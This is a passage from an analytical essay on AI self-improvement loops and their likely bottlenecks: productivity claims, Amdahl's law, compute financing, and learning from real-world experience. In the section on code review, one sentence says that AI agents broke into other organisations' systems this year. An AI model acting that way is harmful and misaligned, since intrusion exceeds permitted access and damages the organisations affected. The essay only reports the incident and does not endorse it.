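A loop weaker than 1 can still speed up research a great deal. At a strength of 0.56, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, with the gains shrinking towards zero and adding up to about 2.3%. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop that can't sustain itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses a different model, also finds that rapid progress can happen without self-amplification. It adds that self-amplification could begin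 before any acceleration was visible.

The loop is probably getting stronger. By October, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If that doubling were real and applied to all research effort, it would meet the condition unless the newer model was more than 4.5 points better. But METR regards these informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. In a July note for METR (2026), Cunningham and one of his co-authors called the paper's calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

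Diminishing returns could weaken the loop again. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. METR has tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and that the labour cost about $2,500 per percentage point of improvement, though this figure is very uncertain. METR then had six AI models work on an already optimized version and let them spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for about four points. The models made only small contributions.

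Patel now expects AI to get past this stage. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes him comparing AI research to mathematics, where models went from failing at addition to solving a famous open problem in about three years. In both fields, he says, developers can check a model's answers and give it thousands of rounds of practice. The comparison is good for small experiments but weaker for ideas that work only in large models, because testing one of those can take weeks and many chips, while a computer can check a formal proof quickly.

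### Delays inside the laboratory

Anthropic's researchers say they are twelve times as productive with AI, yet the company's models are improving only about twice as fast. Exaggeration probably explains some of this gap, but some must come from work that AI hasn't sped up.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much research can speed up without AI helping with more of the work. Suppose AI makes the work it helps with twelve times faster and has made research as a whole 1.7 times faster. AI would then be helping with about 45% of the work, and making that part instant would raise the overall speedup only to 1.8 times. If the staff exaggerate and AI makes assisted work just three times faster, it must be helping with about 62% of the work, and the maximum overall speedup is 2.6 times. Further acceleration therefore depends mostly on AI helping with more of the work.

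Code review is one part of AI research that is still slow. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the company's code. This is an ordinary adoption lag, because Anthropic could remove it by trusting AI reviewers. It has good reason to do that slowly, since AI agents broke into other organisations' systems this year.

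OpenAI's spending suggests how quickly researchers change their habits. Willison (2026) reproduces a company chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from close to zero in February 2026 to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they took it up within weeks. The new model may also have cost more to run, which would raise spending without any change in habits. Coding agents had already been on sale for a year by February, so either the typical OpenAI researcher was slow to adopt them or they weren't yet good enough for research.

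Unlike an adoption lag, a shortage of computing power doesn't go away as people get used to a tool. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Agents now compete with those experiments for chips. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody has established how much extra AI researchers can make up for a lack of experiments, and the main attempt to measure this was inconclusive.

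METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. Delays from habit and review inside a laboratory seem to last weeks or months, which is long enough to slow the loop somewhat but much shorter than the delays at an insurer.

### Who pays for the computing

METR found that computing had kept growing, though no faster than before. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010. In their model, the gains from better algorithms and more computing multiply. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while computing quadruples, computing supplies about 56% of the annual gain in capability. Even if algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite, computing still supplies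 38%. A laboratory that could no longer buy more chips would lose that part of its progress, and would also have less computing for experiments than it had planned.

The loss would be larger if the best algorithms work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A and T both start at 1, a tenfold improvement in algorithms alone leaves capability at 1. If training compute also increases tenfold, capability rises to 100. If capability works this way, automated researchers could produce excellent ideas that would be useless until someone paid for more data centres.

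Customers pay for some of the computing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues say outside investment still covers most of the labs' spending.

Investors eventually want their money back. JPMorgan's analysts estimated in November 2025 that the industry would need about $650 billion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return on the AI investment they expected through 2030. Unconfirmed reports put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $135 billion a year by the autumn of 2026. The table shows how long their revenue would take to reach $650 billion, and the total shortfall until then.

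| Annual growth in revenue | Years to reach $650 billion | Total shortfall before then |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.4 | $0.5 trillion |
| Twofold | 2.3 | $0.7 trillion |
| 50% | 3.9 | $1.2 trillion |
| 28% (recent growth in the share of work hours using AI) | 6.4 | $2.1 trillion |

The estimate covers the whole industry, so counting other companies' sales would shorten these times. If spending plans have grown since 2025, the target is higher and the times are longer.

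Investors have already funded large losses, and they could probably do so for another year or two. They seem much less likely to do so for six years, especially if customers' spending had visibly slowed, because they expect future adoption to repay them. Slow adoption therefore matters little to a capability takeoff that is nearly here, since a laboratory that needs only one more generation of chips can raise the money on its promises. It matters a lot to a takeoff that is ten years away, because a laboratory that needs five more generations will have to show sales to raise the money.

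People who never use AI can also slow its development, even when there is enough money to fund it, by opposing data centres near them. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

### Learning from the world

Outside use may also provide experience that money can't buy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has to learn many important tasks by doing them, as self-driving cars did over two decades of road testing. AlphaZero learned this way in a few hours because it played against itself and its mistakes hurt nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning to be slow in drug testing and economic policy too, where learning something new can require experimenting on people.

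Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that nobody can get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only such source is slow, expensive contact with the real world. If he is right, automating AI research inside a data centre would not be enough to produce a system that is superhuman at everything.

The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. The group argues that self-driving cars have taken so long because today's AI learns inefficiently from data, which better algorithms could fix. It sees no reason why AI should stop at human efficiency. It also points out that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learned more efficiently might find out a great deal about people from them.

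The teenager learning to drive is a good counterexample to any fixed speed limit on learning, although she has already spent sixteen years watching things move. The ChatGPT conversations are less convincing. They exist only because so many people already use ChatGPT, so citing them concedes that outside use is valuable. They do suggest that shallow use might be enough, but a conversation usually records what someone asked and what the model answered, and often leaves out whether the advice worked.

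Efficient learning also doesn't shorten the time it takes to prove that a system is safe. Roughly one person dies in a road accident for every 100 million miles driven in America. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car has a lower death rate, its developer needs about 300 million miles without a death. A thousand cars driving 200 miles a day would take about four years to cover that distance. Ten thousand cars would take five months, but a regulator may not allow ten thousand until the first thousand have done well. Simulations and data on minor crashes can shorten the wait if the regulator trusts them.

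AI research needs less of this outside experience, because a laboratory can experiment on its own models. The need for experience may therefore limit the resulting AI's abilities more than the speed of the research. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" capabilities, which raise economic output. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate first. METR's doubling fits that expectation, because METR measured it mostly on tasks with clear answers.

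They also describe how a narrow acceleration could become a broad one. An AI that was good only at research might discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use. A system using those algorithms could learn a new job about as quickly as a person does, which would remove much of the disadvantage that Patel sees in today's models. A hospital or factory would still have to give it access before it could learn how that workplace runs.
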